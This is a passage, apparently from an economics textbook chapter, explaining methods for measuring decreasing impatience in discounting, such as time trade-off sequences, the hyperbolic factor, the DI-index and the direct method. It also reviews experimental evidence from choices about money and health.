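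D(s + σ) × u(x) = D(t + τ) × u(y)

Rearranging both equations gives

D(t)/D(s) = u(x)/u(y) = D(t + τ)/D(s + σ)

The discount function therefore loses the same share of its value between s and t as between s + σ and t + τ. That share depends on utility, but the researcher doesn't need to know what the share is. Under constant impatience, τ equals σ. Impatience is decreasing if τ is larger than σ and increasing if τ is smaller.

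The exponential discounter above would pass this test, because her wait would be the same at every date.

Some biases cancel as well. People who answer in units of time may give time too much weight, a bias psychologists call scale compatibility. If this bias multiplies the effect of every delay on ln D by the same number, the two waits still match. A bias that affects near and distant dates differently would not cancel.

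Because x and y never enter the calculation, they do not have to be numbers. *A measurement of decreasing impatience for health and money* (Bleichrodt, Gao and Rohde, 2016) used two treatments for chronic back pain, one more effective than the other. The benefits of both lasted exactly one week. Earlier studies of health usually varied how long a benefit lasted, so they had to assume how its utility depends on its duration.

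### Time trade-off sequences

One way to use this cancellation is to make each answer the starting point of the next question. *Time-Tradeoff Sequences for Analyzing Discounting and Time Inconsistency* (Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2010) introduced this method. The name comes from health economics, where a "time trade-off" is usually a question about how many years of life a person would give up to be healthy, but here "time" means the wait before an outcome arrives.

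One participant was indifferent between 700 euros in 5 months and 900 euros in 12 months. With the 700 euros moved to month 12, the participant was indifferent when the 900 euros came in month 18. Three more questions, each starting from the previous answer, gave months 25, 37 and 49. The participant was therefore willing to wait 7, 6, 7, 12 and 12 months for the extra 200 euros. The wait fell only at the second step, which suggests decreasing impatience.

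Each step reduces ln D by the same amount, ln u(900) − ln u(700). This makes it possible to draw the shape of ln D without knowing its scale. For a sequence of dates t₀ to tₙ, the time curve is

[ln D(t) − ln D(tₙ)] / [ln D(t₀) − ln D(tₙ)]

It equals 1 at the first date and 0 at the last, and falls by 1/n at each step. For this participant, it is 1 at month 5, 0.8 at month 12, 0.6 at month 18, 0.4 at month 25, 0.2 at month 37 and 0 at month 49. It falls by 0.03 per month until month 25 and by about 0.017 per month after that. A constant discount rate would give a straight line.

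The formula subtracts a constant from ln D and divides the result by a positive constant. The subtraction doesn't change slopes, and dividing ln D by a positive constant is the same as raising D to a power, which leaves Prelec's measure unchanged. The time curve therefore has the same degree of convexity as ln D. A person whose curve is more convex than another's has impatience that decreases more. Attema and colleagues point out that a researcher can draw the curves with pencil and paper.

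The dates give only a few points on the curve, and the researcher has to fill in the gaps between them. Choosing two outcomes closer in value gives shorter steps and more detail. If two people's curves cross, neither is more convex overall, and ranking them requires a summary number such as the area index.

The time curve does not show how heavily a person discounts. For the participant in the example, the same curve implies that the weight at month 49 is 57% of the weight at month 5 if 900 euros has 1.12 times the utility of 700, but only 28% if utility is linear and the ratio is 9/7. To find the level of discounting, a researcher needs either one such utility ratio or one choice between plans with payments at two dates. Attema and colleagues used such a choice, comparing 700 euros in both months 12 and 16 with 700 euros in both months 6 and 24. Comparing plans does not require knowing utility,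 but it assumes separability, which single dated outcomes do not require.

The method's main weakness is that an error in one answer affects the later ones. For the woman with the discount function 1/(1 + 0.1t) and linear utility, who chooses between 100 and 120 euros, the correct dates are months 2, 4.4 and 7.28, so her waits are 2, 2.4 and 2.88 months. If she says 3 months instead of 2 at the first step and makes no other mistake, the later dates become 5.6 and 8.72. Her waits are then 3, 2.6 and 3.12 months, so her impatience seems to increase at first. The one-month error also grows to 1.44 months by the third date.

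Attema and colleagues cite two analyses of similar chained methods in research on risk, both of which found that accumulated errors had little effect. They also made the chain harder to notice by asking the first question of all four sequences before the second question of any. Neither point rules out a systematic error in the first answer, which would distort the measured change at the dates that matter most for the present.

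### The hyperbolic factor

A sequence describes a whole curve, but a study that compares many people may need a single number. Rohde (2010), in *The hyperbolic factor*, proposed one that requires only two indifferences:

H = (τ − σ) / (tσ − sτ)

The formula comes from generalized hyperbolic discounting, D(t) = (1 + αt)^(−β/α). Since both waits cost the same share of the discount function's value,

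(1 + αt)/(1 + αs) = (1 + α(t + τ))/(1 + α(s + σ))

The exponent β/α cancels because it applies to both sides. Multiplying out gives σ(1 + αt) = τ(1 + αs), and solving for α gives the hyperbolic factor.

The woman with α = 0.1 accepts 120 euros in month 2 instead of 100 now, and 120 in month 14 instead of 100 in month 10. Here s is 0 and t is 2. The 100 euros is delayed by σ = 10 months and the 120 by τ = 12, so H is 2/20, or 0.1. Moving the 100 euros from month 10 to month 20 moves the 120 from month 14 to month 26. Now s is 10 and t is 14, so H is 2/(140 − 120), which is again 0.1.

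Rohde proved that under discounted utility, the factor is the same positive number for all indifference pairs only if the person is a generalized hyperbolic discounter. Researchers can therefore test this model without assuming anything about utility. The factor is always zero for an exponential discounter, and it is zero for a quasi-hyperbolic discounter unless s is the present.

However, a researcher who finds a constant positive factor cannot tell whether discounting is proportional or generalized hyperbolic. Proportional discounting is the special case in which β equals α, and the factor measures only α. More choices between single dated outcomes would not help, because they determine the discount function only up to a power. The researcher would need separate evidence about utility or data on choices between plans with several outcomes.

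The factor also fails when impatience decreases strongly. In the earlier example, a person is indifferent between 100 dollars in one week and 105 in two. If the 100 dollars is moved to week 4, s is 1, t is 2 and σ is 3. The table gives the hyperbolic factor for different answers about when the 105 dollars must come to keep the person indifferent.

| Week in which 105 dollars matches 100 in week 4 | Change in impatience | Hyperbolic factor |
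|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Increasing | −0.14 |
| 5 | Constant | 0 |
| 6.5 | Moderately decreasing | 1 |
| 7.9 | Moderately decreasing | 29 |
| 8 | Strongly decreasing | Infinite |
| 9 | Strongly decreasing | −4 |

As the answer moves from week 6.5 to week 8, the denominator approaches zero and the factor rises without limit. Beyond week 8, the factor is negative, so a researcher who looked only at the sign would classify a person with very strongly decreasing impatience as increasingly impatient. Just below week 8, the sign is right, but a tiny difference in the answer changes the factor greatly, which makes averages unreliable. The problem cannot arise when s is the present, because the denominator is then tσ, which is always positive.

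### The DI-index

Rohde later replaced the denominator. Her DI-index uses the same two indifferences:

DI = (τ − σ) / (σ(t − s))

The original wait is t − s, and adding the delay lengthens it by τ − σ. The index is therefore the proportional increase in the wait per unit of added delay. When the woman in the running example is asked to wait from month 10 instead of from now, her wait doubles from two months to four. Dividing this 100% increase by the ten months of added delay gives an index of 0.1 per month.

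The denominator is always positive, so the index has the right sign for everyone. In the choice between 100 and 105 dollars, the index is 0.5 if the match comes in week 6.5, 0.97 in week 7.9, 1 in week 8 and 1.33 in week 9.

*Decreasing Impatience for Health Outcomes and Its Relation With Healthy Behavior* (Attema and Lipman, 2018) illustrates the calculation with a person who chooses between two treatments. She is indifferent between the worse treatment now and the better one in month 5, between the worse one in month 2 and the better one in month 8, and between the worse one in month 4 and the better one in month 13. The gaps between the two treatments are therefore 5, 6 and 9 months.

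| Indifferences, as (worse treatment, better treatment) | s | t | σ | τ | DI-index | Hyperbolic factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) and (2, 8) | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1/10 = 0.1 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| (2, 8) and (4, 13) | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

The two measures always agree when s is zero, as in the first row. Both are higher in the second row, which rules out generalized hyperbolic discounting. With α = 0.1, her third answer should have been month 11 instead of 13.

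The example also shows how sensitive the results are to one answer. Three indifferences are enough to calculate two index values because both use the middle one, but an error in that indifference pushes the values in opposite directions. If she had said month 9 instead of month 8, the DI-index values would be 0.2 and 0.14, and the hyperbolic factor would be 0.2 both times, as generalized hyperbolic discounting predicts.

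Rohde proved that the DI-index approaches Prelec's measure as the added delay and the difference between the outcomes shrink, if the discount function is smooth enough. Since the two waits reduce ln D by the same amount, moving s by σ must change ln D as much as moving t by τ. When σ and τ are small, r(s) × σ is therefore about equal to r(t) × τ, where r is the discount rate. Then τ/σ is about r(s)/r(t), and (τ − σ)/σ is about (r(s) − r(t))/r(t), the proportional drop in the discount rate between s and t. Dividing by t − s gives the proportional drop per unit of time, which is Prelec's measure.

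For generalized hyperbolic discounting, the index equals Prelec's measure at s, whatever the size of the delays. In the running example, it falls from 0.1 at the start to 0.05 at month 10. The hyperbolic factor stays at 0.1, so it does not show that the person's impatience decreases less strongly over time.

For other discount functions, the approximation can be poor at the delays that experiments use. A CADI discounter with c = 0.3 per week has a Prelec measure of 0.3 at every delay. If she is indifferent between 100 dollars in one week and 105 in two, adding three weeks to the first date gives a DI-index of 0.79, while adding a tenth of a week gives 0.36. Both values have the correct sign, but the sizes of different people's indices can be compared safely only if everyone faces the same added delay.

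Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, for example, the DI-index at the present, where Prelec's measure does not exist, equals θ/(σt), where θ is the number of extra periods that a person will wait once the worse outcome is no longer immediate. If θ is 3.4, as in the earlier example, and her first wait t is one period, the index is 3.4 for an added delay σ of one period and 0.34 for an added delay of ten. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but the index divides the single jump in her patience by a longer delay.

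### Two ways to find the indifferences

Rohde describes two procedures for measuring the index. In Procedure T, which she prefers on theoretical grounds, the researcher fixes the two dates and the better outcome, asks participants which worse outcome would be equally good, and then uses their answer in a second question about dates. In Procedure P, which is more practical, the researcher fixes both outcomes and asks only about dates.

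| | Procedure T | Procedure P |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher fixes | s, t, y and τ | x, y, s and σ |
| The participant states | x, then σ | t, then the date t + τ |
| Chaining | The second question uses the first answer | Neither question depends on the other's answer |
| Real incentives | Participants may gain from a false first answer | Participants have no such reason to misreport |
| Health states | Difficult, because x must vary in fine steps | Suitable, because only dates vary |
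| Indifference always exists | Yes, if the person is impatient | No |

With real money, chaining matters because a participant who sees through Procedure T can overstate x to be offered a larger amount in the next question. Chaining also requires a computer or an interviewer, which makes it hard to use in large surveys. Procedure P has the further advantage that both answers are dates, so the bias from overweighting time cancels. That bias may not cancel in Procedure T, because the first answer is an amount and the second is a date.

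Procedure T measures everyone between the same two dates, whereas the period Procedure P covers depends on each person's answers. For the same outcomes, an impatient person may state a wait of one week and a patient person a wait of one year, in which case their index values describe very different stretches of time.

Researchers can ask participants to name the date directly, as Attema and colleagues did for their sequences. This is fast, but choices tend to produce fewer inconsistencies. A common alternative is a choice list, in which every row offers the same earlier outcome or a better one whose delay increases from row to row. Most people choose the better outcome at first and switch to the earlier one further down. Rohde offered 40 euros after one day or 50 euros after a delay of up to 51 weeks, and took the midpoint of the two delays between which a person switched as the date. In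 two more lists, the 40 euros came two and four weeks later.

She drew four participants in each session at random and paid each of them for one randomly selected decision. Even the earliest payment came by bank transfer a day later, so that both options were equally easy to collect. Her lists therefore contain no truly immediate reward.

Bleichrodt and colleagues combined the list with separate choices. They first offered the better outcome in 100 weeks, then adjusted the delay until they had narrowed the switching point to a range of at most 13 weeks. The participant then filled out a list. This procedure can cover long delays in steps of one week without a list of hundreds of rows.

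### People who never switch

A list can measure only people who switch between the options. Rohde's experiment had 107 participants after she excluded people with contradictory or otherwise unusable answers, but she could calculate the index between the first two lists for only 94 of them and between the last two for only 91. The others always chose to wait for the 50 euros in at least one list.

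The problem was larger for Attema and Lipman, who gave 99 students lists of choices about their own health and about treating 40 patients sooner or 50 later. Twelve students never switched in either task, and 26 never switched in the one about other patients. Leaving them out raises the estimated discount rates, since they were the most willing to wait. For the task about other patients, the average rate was close to 30% per year without them and between about 10% and 20% with them, depending on the rate assigned to them.

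Excluding these people has a less clear effect on measured decreasing impatience. Rohde suggests that the most patient people may also be closest to constant impatience, so that leaving them out exaggerates deviations from it. But some of the excluded people have a switching point in the first list and none in the second. They have become more willing to wait, which is decreasing impatience, although its size can't be measured. Rohde could classify one such person in the first comparison and three in the second comparison. Excluding this group therefore understates decreasing impatience.

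Longer lists or larger units of time would capture people who are more patient, but Attema and Lipman note that a list in years instead of months would be less precise for people who switch early. Even when Bleichrodt and colleagues used delays of up to 500 weeks, six of their 75 participants still preferred to wait in at least one case. For some discount functions, such as CADI with a large c, there may be no date late enough to make the person indifferent.

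The lists also exclude negative discounting. Someone who would rather have a good outcome later has no reason to switch as the better outcome moves further away, and the theory behind the DI-index assumes that people are impatient.

### The direct method

The direct method uses outcomes that last for a period instead of arriving at a single date. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) explain it with weekly payments in *Measuring Discounting Without Measuring Utility*. If a person finds receiving 10 euros in each of weeks 11 to 20 as good as receiving 10 euros in each of weeks 42 to 52, the two periods have the same total discount weight, because the utility of 10 euros is the same on both sides and cancels.

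The 2018 study by Attema and colleagues applied this to a period of 20 years. Participants imagined having back pain that a treatment could remove. They chose between being healthy first and having back pain afterwards, or the reverse, while the researchers varied the date of the change. Let C(m) be the share of the total discount weight that falls before date m. If a person is indifferent when the change comes at m, then

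C(m) × u(healthy) + (1 − C(m)) × u(pain) = C(m) × u(pain) + (1 − C(m)) × u(healthy)

This simplifies to (2C(m) − 1) × (u(healthy) − u(pain)) = 0. Since she prefers being healthy, C(m) must be one half, so the date m divides the 20 years into two parts that she values equally. Splitting each part in the same way gives the dates at which a quarter and three quarters of the weight have passed, and further splits give more such dates.

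For an exponential discounter with a continuous rate δ and a period of T years, the share of the weight before m is (1 − e^(−δm))/(1 − e^(−δT)). Setting this to one half gives

m = −ln[(1 + e^(−δT))/2] / δ

Over 20 years, the midpoint is 7.0 years at a discount rate of 6.5%, 8.9 years at 2.2%, and 10 years without discounting. A midpoint after 10 years means negative discounting. Unlike the three tools based on single dated outcomes, the direct method therefore measures the level of discounting as well as its shape, and it can include people who prefer to have the benefit later.

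The method's main assumption is separability, which means that how much a person values good health in year 15 does not depend on whether she was in pain before. In an earlier test that Attema and colleagues cite, this held for 80% of participants. The method is also chained, because the first midpoint becomes a boundary in later questions.

The unit of time is a more serious limitation. Participants in pilot sessions found months difficult, so the study used whole years. In one example, a 40-year-old prefers to be healthy first if the change comes at age 44 but not at 43. The researchers recorded a midpoint of 43.5 but used 44 in the next questions. At low discount rates, moving the midpoint by one year changes the estimated rate by about two percentage points.

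Such rounding can hide even a large fall in the discount rate. The table compares an exponential discounter at 6.5% per year with a proportional discounter who has the same midpoint. The proportional discounter's rate falls from 12.6% at the start to 3.6% after 20 years.

| Share of total weight before the date | Exponential | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 1.5 years | 1.4 years |
| One quarter | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
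| One half | 7.0 years | 7.0 years |
| Three quarters | 12.1 years | 12.5 years |
| Seven eighths | 15.6 years | 15.9 years |

The two people's dates always differ by less than half a year, so answers in whole years can hardly distinguish them. A good fit of constant discounting to such data is therefore weak evidence that an individual's rate is constant.

An effect limited to the near future is even harder to detect. Suppose the exponential discounter also gives everything after the first month only 70% of its usual weight. This would strongly favor today in a choice between today and next month, but it moves the midpoint of the 20 years by only about ten days.

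## Evidence from choices about money

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. With linear utility, these answers imply continuous discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19% per year. Many later studies found a similar decline, though it may occur mostly over short waits. According to the online textbook chapter *Exponential discounting anomalies*, Frederick and colleagues plotted discount factors from published studies and found that longer time horizons implied more patience, but this relationship disappeared when they excluded studies with horizons of a year or less.

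Thaler's answers do not determine the shape of discounting, because each involves a different amount of money, so utility does not cancel. A constant rate of 10% per year fits all three if 20 dollars has 1.01 times the utility of 15 dollars, 50 dollars has 1.11 times and 100 dollars has 2.72 times. This utility function would be odd, since the second 50 dollars would add more utility than the first. Utility therefore probably does not explain the whole decline, but the answers are not enough to tell how much it explains. Thaler also started all three waits on the same day and varied only their length, whereas a test of decreasing impatience has to move both options further into the future.

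### Experiments that do not require utility

Time trade-off sequences change the dates of the options and keep the amounts fixed. Attema and colleagues used four sequences with 55 students from Rotterdam and Maastricht, who received 10 euros for taking part but made hypothetical choices. Three sequences started today and offered 700 or 900 euros, 2,800 or 3,300 euros, and 1,600 or 1,900 euros. The fourth offered 700 or 900 euros but started in month 5. In each sequence the students named five dates.

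The results contradicted most of the literature. In all four sequences, the median wait became shorter after the first step and then stayed roughly the same, so impatience increased at first and was constant afterwards. The table shows how many students fell into each group. A student counted as increasingly impatient, for example, if at least half of the changes in her wait were decreases.

| Changes in the wait | Decreasing impatience | Constant impatience | Increasing impatience | Unclassified |
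|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wait starts today | 3 | 8 | 36 | 8 |
| First wait starts later | 5 | 21 | 6 | 23 |
| All changes together | 3 | 18 | 10 | 24 |

Students could produce this pattern by accident if they overstated the first date in a chain, but one comparison avoids this problem. The first questions of two sequences offered the same choice of 700 or 900 euros, one starting today and the other in month 5, and the students accepted a significantly shorter wait when the choice started in month 5. Both were first answers, so an error common to first answers cannot explain the difference. Many students also told the interviewers that a short delay did not bother them much but they disliked further delay after a long wait.

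Rohde reports that 80% of these students also showed strongly decreasing impatience at least once. The participant described earlier, who named months 18, 25 and 37 in succession, is an example. Multiplying both delays by 25/18 would have moved the 900 euros from month 25 to about month 35, but the participant accepted month 37. An answer of month 34 would have removed the effect. Since each student's four sequences contained sixteen changes in the wait, a single instance is weak evidence of a stable preference.

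Rohde's own experiment used real payments and avoided chaining. The 107 students chose between 40 euros and a later 50 euros in three lists, with the 40 euros paid two weeks later in each successive list.

| Change in impatience | From the first list to the second | From the second list to the third |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | 43 | 36 |
| Constant | 28 | 21 |
| Increasing | 23 | 34 |

Over the first interval, significantly more students had decreasing than increasing impatience (p = 0.019 in a sign test). Over the second, the two groups were almost equal in size (p = 0.905).

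Rohde concludes that the group as a whole fits quasi-hyperbolic discounting or a two-stage exponential model, in which the discount rate is constant up to some date and constant at a different level afterwards. But the earliest payment came a day later, so quasi-hyperbolic discounting predicts no change in the discount rate unless tomorrow still counts as the present. Her first experiment, which had a similar design, found constant impatience in the near future as well, so only one of the two experiments supports an early decrease.

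Two details make the individual results less certain. Rohde excluded 13 of her original 125 participants because they named an earlier date for the 50 euros when the 40 euros came later. Such answers violate the assumption that people want good outcomes sooner, but they are also an extreme form of increasing impatience, so excluding them lowers the count of participants who showed it. A student's DI-index over the first interval also did not correlate significantly with her index over the second. This may be partly because an error in the middle answer raises one index and lowers the other. One value of the index is still a poor guide to how a person's impatience will change at other dates. Neither value correlated with self-reported problems of self-control.

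### Measuring utility along with discounting

Researchers can also measure utility first and then use it to find the discount function. Abdellaoui, Attema and Bleichrodt (2010), in *Intertemporal Tradeoffs for Gains and Losses*, did this with 67 students, again using hypothetical money. One option offered a 50% chance of 500 euros now, plus a sure amount in a year. The other offered a 50% chance of 2,000 euros now but nothing in a year. The researchers varied the sure amount until the student was indifferent. They then added that amount to the second option, found the larger sure amount in the first option that made the student indifferent again, and continued in this way for six steps.

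Each step compensates for the same difference between the two lotteries, so each adds the same utility, whatever weight the student gives to a year's delay. The median amounts were 570, 1,020, 1,590, 2,280, 3,030 and 3,780 euros. A person with these answers might find 3,030 euros now as good as 3,780 in two years. Since 3,030 euros is five steps and 3,780 is six, her weight for two years would then be 5/6, or a discount rate of 9.5% per year. Assuming linear utility would instead give a weight of 0.80 and a rate of 11.7%. This method requires separability because it adds up utilities from two dates.

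The median discount rate for gains was 12.8% per year over three months, 8.3% over one year, 10.8% over three years and 8.0% over four, so it fell overall but not steadily. For losses, the median rate fell from 6.8% to 4.6%. Of the 67 students, 55 had rates that mainly fell with delay for gains, and 47 did for losses.

The decline was too small for any hyperbolic model to fit everyone better than constant discounting did. With gains, constant discounting fitted best for 23 students, Harvey's power function for 26 and quasi-hyperbolic discounting for only 9. The median β in the quasi-hyperbolic model was 0.99, so the typical student discounted everything that was not immediate by about an extra 1%. Assuming linear utility would have changed many individual results considerably but the results for the whole group very little.

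A later study, *Sign-dependence in intertemporal choice* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and l'Haridon, 2013), estimated utility and discounting together in two experiments. In the first, 65 students in Rotterdam answered questions about hypothetical gains and losses. In the second, 50 students in Paris answered questions about gains only, and each had a one-in-twenty chance of receiving what they had chosen in one of the questions. For gains, the parameter α of generalized hyperbolic discounting was 0.26 per year in Rotterdam and 0.22 in Paris. With either value, the discount rate falls by about a fifth over the first year. Initial discount rates differed much more, at 18% per year in Rotterdam and 53% in Paris.

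For losses, α was 0.62, so the rate fell by 38% in the first year. How quickly a person's impatience decreased for gains was almost unrelated to how quickly it decreased for losses, with a correlation of 0.07. The 2010 study found a correlation of 0.05. Decreasing impatience for money may therefore depend on the kind of choice, or these methods may measure it too imprecisely to compare individuals.

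Other economists have estimated utility from choices between lotteries and applied it to choices over time. In a 2008 study of Danes, Steffen Andersen and colleagues found that this reduced the estimated discount rate from 25% to 10% per year, and that a large majority had constant impatience. But all their payments came at least a month later, so the study could not detect any extra weight people give to the present. In 2011 Kan Takeuchi reported discount rates that first rose with delay and then fell, with increasing impatience in 362 of 550 observations. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and l'Haridon object that both studies assume that utility is the same for risk and for time, and that people follow expected utility, an assumption that many experiments have rejected.

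### Dividing money between two dates

People choosing between two fixed amounts must take all the money at one date. In *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) instead let 97 students at the University of California, San Diego, divide 100 tokens between a sooner and a later payment in each of 45 decisions. Later tokens were worth 20 or 25 cents each, and sooner ones between 10 and 20 cents. The sooner payment came the same day, in 1 week or in 5 weeks, and the later one came 5, 10 or 14 weeks after that.

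Suppose that the utility of a payment c is c^α/α, so that α = 1 means linear utility, and that waiting for k days multiplies the money by 1 + r. If the sooner payment comes today, the best division satisfies

sooner payment / later payment = [βδ^k(1 + r)]^(1/(α − 1))

If the sooner payment comes later than today, β drops out, so we can detect present bias by comparing divisions with the same k and r but different starting dates. Andreoni and Sprenger's estimates of α were mostly around 0.9. With that value, a β of 0.7 would make the ratio about 35 times higher when the sooner payment comes today than when it comes later.

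At each interest rate, students allocated about the same number of tokens to the sooner payment whether it came today, in a week or in five weeks. Estimates of β ranged from 1.004 to 1.028 depending on the specification, which is slightly in the direction of future bias. The estimated discount rate was between 25% and 38% per year. Students differed widely, however, and 36 of the 97 took all the money at a single date in every choice, as people with linear utility would.

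### How many people become more impatient

The common hyperbolic models rule out increasing impatience, so how often it occurs matters when choosing a model. Rohde collected figures from earlier work, including studies by Meier and Sprenger (2010), Epper and colleagues (2011), Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014) and Courtemanche and colleagues (2015). The table combines some of these figures with her own results and includes one from Bleichrodt, Gao and Rohde's comparison of back-pain treatments and money.

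| Study | Treatment of utility | Increasing impatience for money |
|---|---|---|
| Attema and colleagues | Cancels | 65% from today; 11% from later dates |
| Rohde | Cancels | 24% over the first interval; 37% over the second |
| Bleichrodt, Gao and Rohde | Cancels | 35% |
| Montiel Olea and Strzalecki | No assumption | At least 30% |
| Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2010 | Measured | 18% for gains; 27% for losses |
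| Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2013 | Estimated | 2% in Rotterdam; 26% in Paris |
| Epper and colleagues | Estimated | 17% |
| Meier and Sprenger | Assumed linear | 9% |
| Courtemanche and colleagues | Assumed linear | 8% |

The studies that make no assumption about utility generally report the highest shares, but they tend to classify people by the direction of only a few changes. Someone with constant impatience who makes small random errors will appear increasingly impatient about as often as decreasingly impatient. Such errors would produce nearly equal groups, like those in Rohde's second interval.

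In the 2010 study by Abdellaoui and colleagues, the number of students classed as increasingly impatient depended heavily on the criterion. For gains, 12 of the 67 students had discount rates that mostly rose with delay. Fitting Ebert and Prelec's function instead gave 19 students estimates that implied increasing impatience, but only 3 of these estimates differed significantly from constant impatience. Another 18 students had significantly decreasing impatience, and the remaining 46 may well have had constant impatience. Random error cannot explain every result, however. In the sequences that started today, Attema and colleagues found 36 students with increasing impatience and only 3 with decreasing impatience.

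### Doubts about being paid

A participant who can take cash today but has to trust a researcher to send money later has a reason other than time preference to prefer the cash. Suppose she discounts exponentially but thinks any later payment will arrive only with probability p. If she weights outcomes by their probabilities, she values a later amount at p × δ^t × u(x). This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β equal to p, so a 5% chance of not being paid has the same effect as a β of 0.95. If the risk instead grows steadily with delay, it raises her discount rate without making her impatience decrease.

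Andreoni and Sprenger took unusual care to remove such doubts. They recruited only students with a campus mailbox and delivered every payment there, including those due on the same day. Every student received two checks regardless of their choices, because the researchers split a 10-dollar participation fee between the two dates. The students addressed the envelopes themselves and wrote the amounts and dates inside the flap. They also got Andreoni's business card and were invited to call him if a check did not arrive. In a survey afterwards, 97% of respondents said they trusted the payments. In a separate experiment, the two researchers made some payments riskier than others, and a hyperbolic pattern appeared.

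The Paris experiment did less to equalize the two options. Students who chose the immediate amount received it on the spot, while those who chose the later amount left an address and waited for a message, due 15 days before the payment. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about later payments may have raised the discount rate, although no student expressed doubt. But α was no higher in Paris than in Rotterdam, so any such uncertainty seems to have affected the level of impatience more than how it changed with delay.

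A front-end delay postpones even the earliest payment, so both options depend on the same promise to pay. But it also removes the immediate reward that may cause present bias. In Andreoni and Sprenger's study, students had to wait only until they could collect a check from their mailbox, but the authors concede that even a delay of a few hours might have hidden present bias.

Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How Soon is Now?*, avoided this trade-off by paying participants through M-Pesa, a mobile money system that can transfer funds to a phone in real time. They asked 494 people in Kenya to divide money between dates. Some same-day payments arrived immediately after the session and others at the close of the business day. Transaction costs were the same for sooner and later payments, but participants still showed present bias, with β between 0.90 and 0.92. The result does not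 show why the Californian students differed, since the two groups also had very different incomes and access to credit.

### Borrowing and saving

Choices about money may not reveal time preference even when the payments are certain to arrive, because people care about when they consume and do not have to spend money on the day they receive it. Robin Cubitt and Daniel Read examined this problem in detail in 2007.

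Suppose one of Rohde's participants can borrow at 20% per year and has to choose between 40 euros tomorrow and 50 euros ten weeks later. However impatient she is, she should choose the 50 euros. If she wants to spend 40 euros tomorrow, she can borrow that amount, repay about 41.40 euros after ten weeks and keep the rest. She should accept any wait up to about 64 weeks, when her debt would reach 50 euros. This limit is the same if she would receive the 40 euros in four weeks instead of tomorrow, so she appears to have constant impatience even if her preferences over consumption are strongly hyperbolic.

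A temporary lack of cash can have the opposite effect. A student who has run out of money this week but expects a grant next month may take the 40 euros tomorrow, yet be willing to wait when both payments come after the grant. Her choices then show decreasing impatience because her finances will change, even if her discount rate is constant. The objection therefore does not predict a single direction of error, since good access to credit can hide decreasing impatience.

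Few people seem to take full advantage of borrowing. The woman who can borrow at 20% would never switch to the 40 euros in Rohde's lists, which offered waits of at most 51 weeks, but at least 94 of the 107 students did switch. Andreoni and Sprenger cite an experiment by Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams in which telling participants about outside interest rates and how to profit from them made them only slightly more patient. They also cite Meier and Sprenger, who compared people's choices with their credit reports and found that credit constraints were generally unrelated to the answers. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that researchers still disagree. Some believe that outside interest rates and cash shortages drive most choices in these experiments, while others see little evidence that people fit such small payments into a lifetime plan.

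Still, even people who never borrow may not spend a 20-dollar check right away. Andreoni and Sprenger's students reported spending about 7 dollars a day, so they could easily have spent the money over several days. The authors therefore think researchers should be surprised to find present bias in money experiments when participants have even modest savings.

A more direct test uses rewards or burdens that people cannot shift between dates by borrowing or saving. In 2015, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger used unpleasant work, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters. Students divided tasks between two future dates, then divided them again when the earlier date arrived. The second time, they put off more of the work. The estimated β was about 0.9 for effort, but about 0.97 for money in a companion experiment. Borrowing and saving could explain why there was so little present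 bias for money. However, the effort experiment tests time consistency, whereas most money experiments test constant impatience.

Other comparisons suggest that money is a special case. In Montiel Olea and Strzalecki's study, at least 30% of participants had increasing impatience for money but only 10% for ice cream. Abdellaoui, Gutierrez and Kemel (2018), in *Temporal discounting of gains and losses of time*, changed the number of hours people had to work under a contract. Their results for money were standard, but participants discounted gains of free time heavily. This finding concerns the level of impatience, not how it changes with delay.

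### Pooled estimates of present bias

Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang combined 81 estimates of β from 62 papers in a 2021 meta-analysis. The average was 0.82 for money (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90) and 0.66 for other rewards (0.51 to 0.85). The estimates varied widely with the participants, the method and how researchers paid the participants.

Such averages are too low if researchers are more likely to publish results that show present bias. Small studies give imprecise estimates of β, some far below 1 and some above it. If those above 1 go unpublished, the published imprecise estimates will be further below 1 on average than the precise ones. Cheung and colleagues found signs of such selection. After correcting for it, they estimated β at 0.87 for all rewards together, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.92.

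Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer looked only at experiments that, like Andreoni and Sprenger's, let people divide a budget between dates. In 220 estimates from 28 articles, they also found present bias on average, along with modest selective reporting. The type of reward explained the most variation, but its effect weakened after they corrected for selective reporting. The contrast between money and effort may therefore be smaller than the best-known experiments suggest. In the money studies, β also depended on how long participants had to wait for the payment that counted as "now".

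A pooled β does not directly measure the degree of decreasing impatience, because its effect depends on the discount rate. A β of 0.87 has the same effect as about six extra months of delay if the discount rate is 30% per year, and about a year and a half if it is 10%. A β below 1 also does not show that the quasi-hyperbolic model is right, because a person whose discount rate falls gradually will also appear to have a β below 1 if researchers fit that model to her choices.

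## Evidence from choices about health

It is hard to infer people's time preference from their choices about money, because they can borrow and save it. Nobody can borrow a healthy week from next year, so interest rates should not distort choices about health, as Bleichrodt and Johannesson point out in *Time Preference for Health* (2001).

Health, however, brings its own difficulties. Researchers cannot reward participants with health, and it would be unethical to treat patients according to their answers in an experiment, so the choices are hypothetical. Health states also last for a period of time rather than occurring on a single date. Most participants are well, so they have to imagine an illness to judge what relief from it would be worth.

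### Fixing how long relief lasts

Results from studies that vary the length of an illness depend on how much worse a longer illness is assumed to be. Suppose a person discounts at a constant 10% per year, and each extra day of illness feels worse to her than the one before. If the disutility of d days is e^(d/40) − 1, then 20 days of illness now are as bad as 28.6 days in five years or 47.0 days in thirteen. A researcher who treats every day as equally bad would infer a rate of 7.4% from the first answer and 6.8% from the second. Both rates are too low, and they fall with delay even though her actual rate is constant.

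Bleichrodt and Johannesson add that such studies usually discount for the delay before a spell of illness but not for the time that passes during it, as if a year of illness happened all at once.

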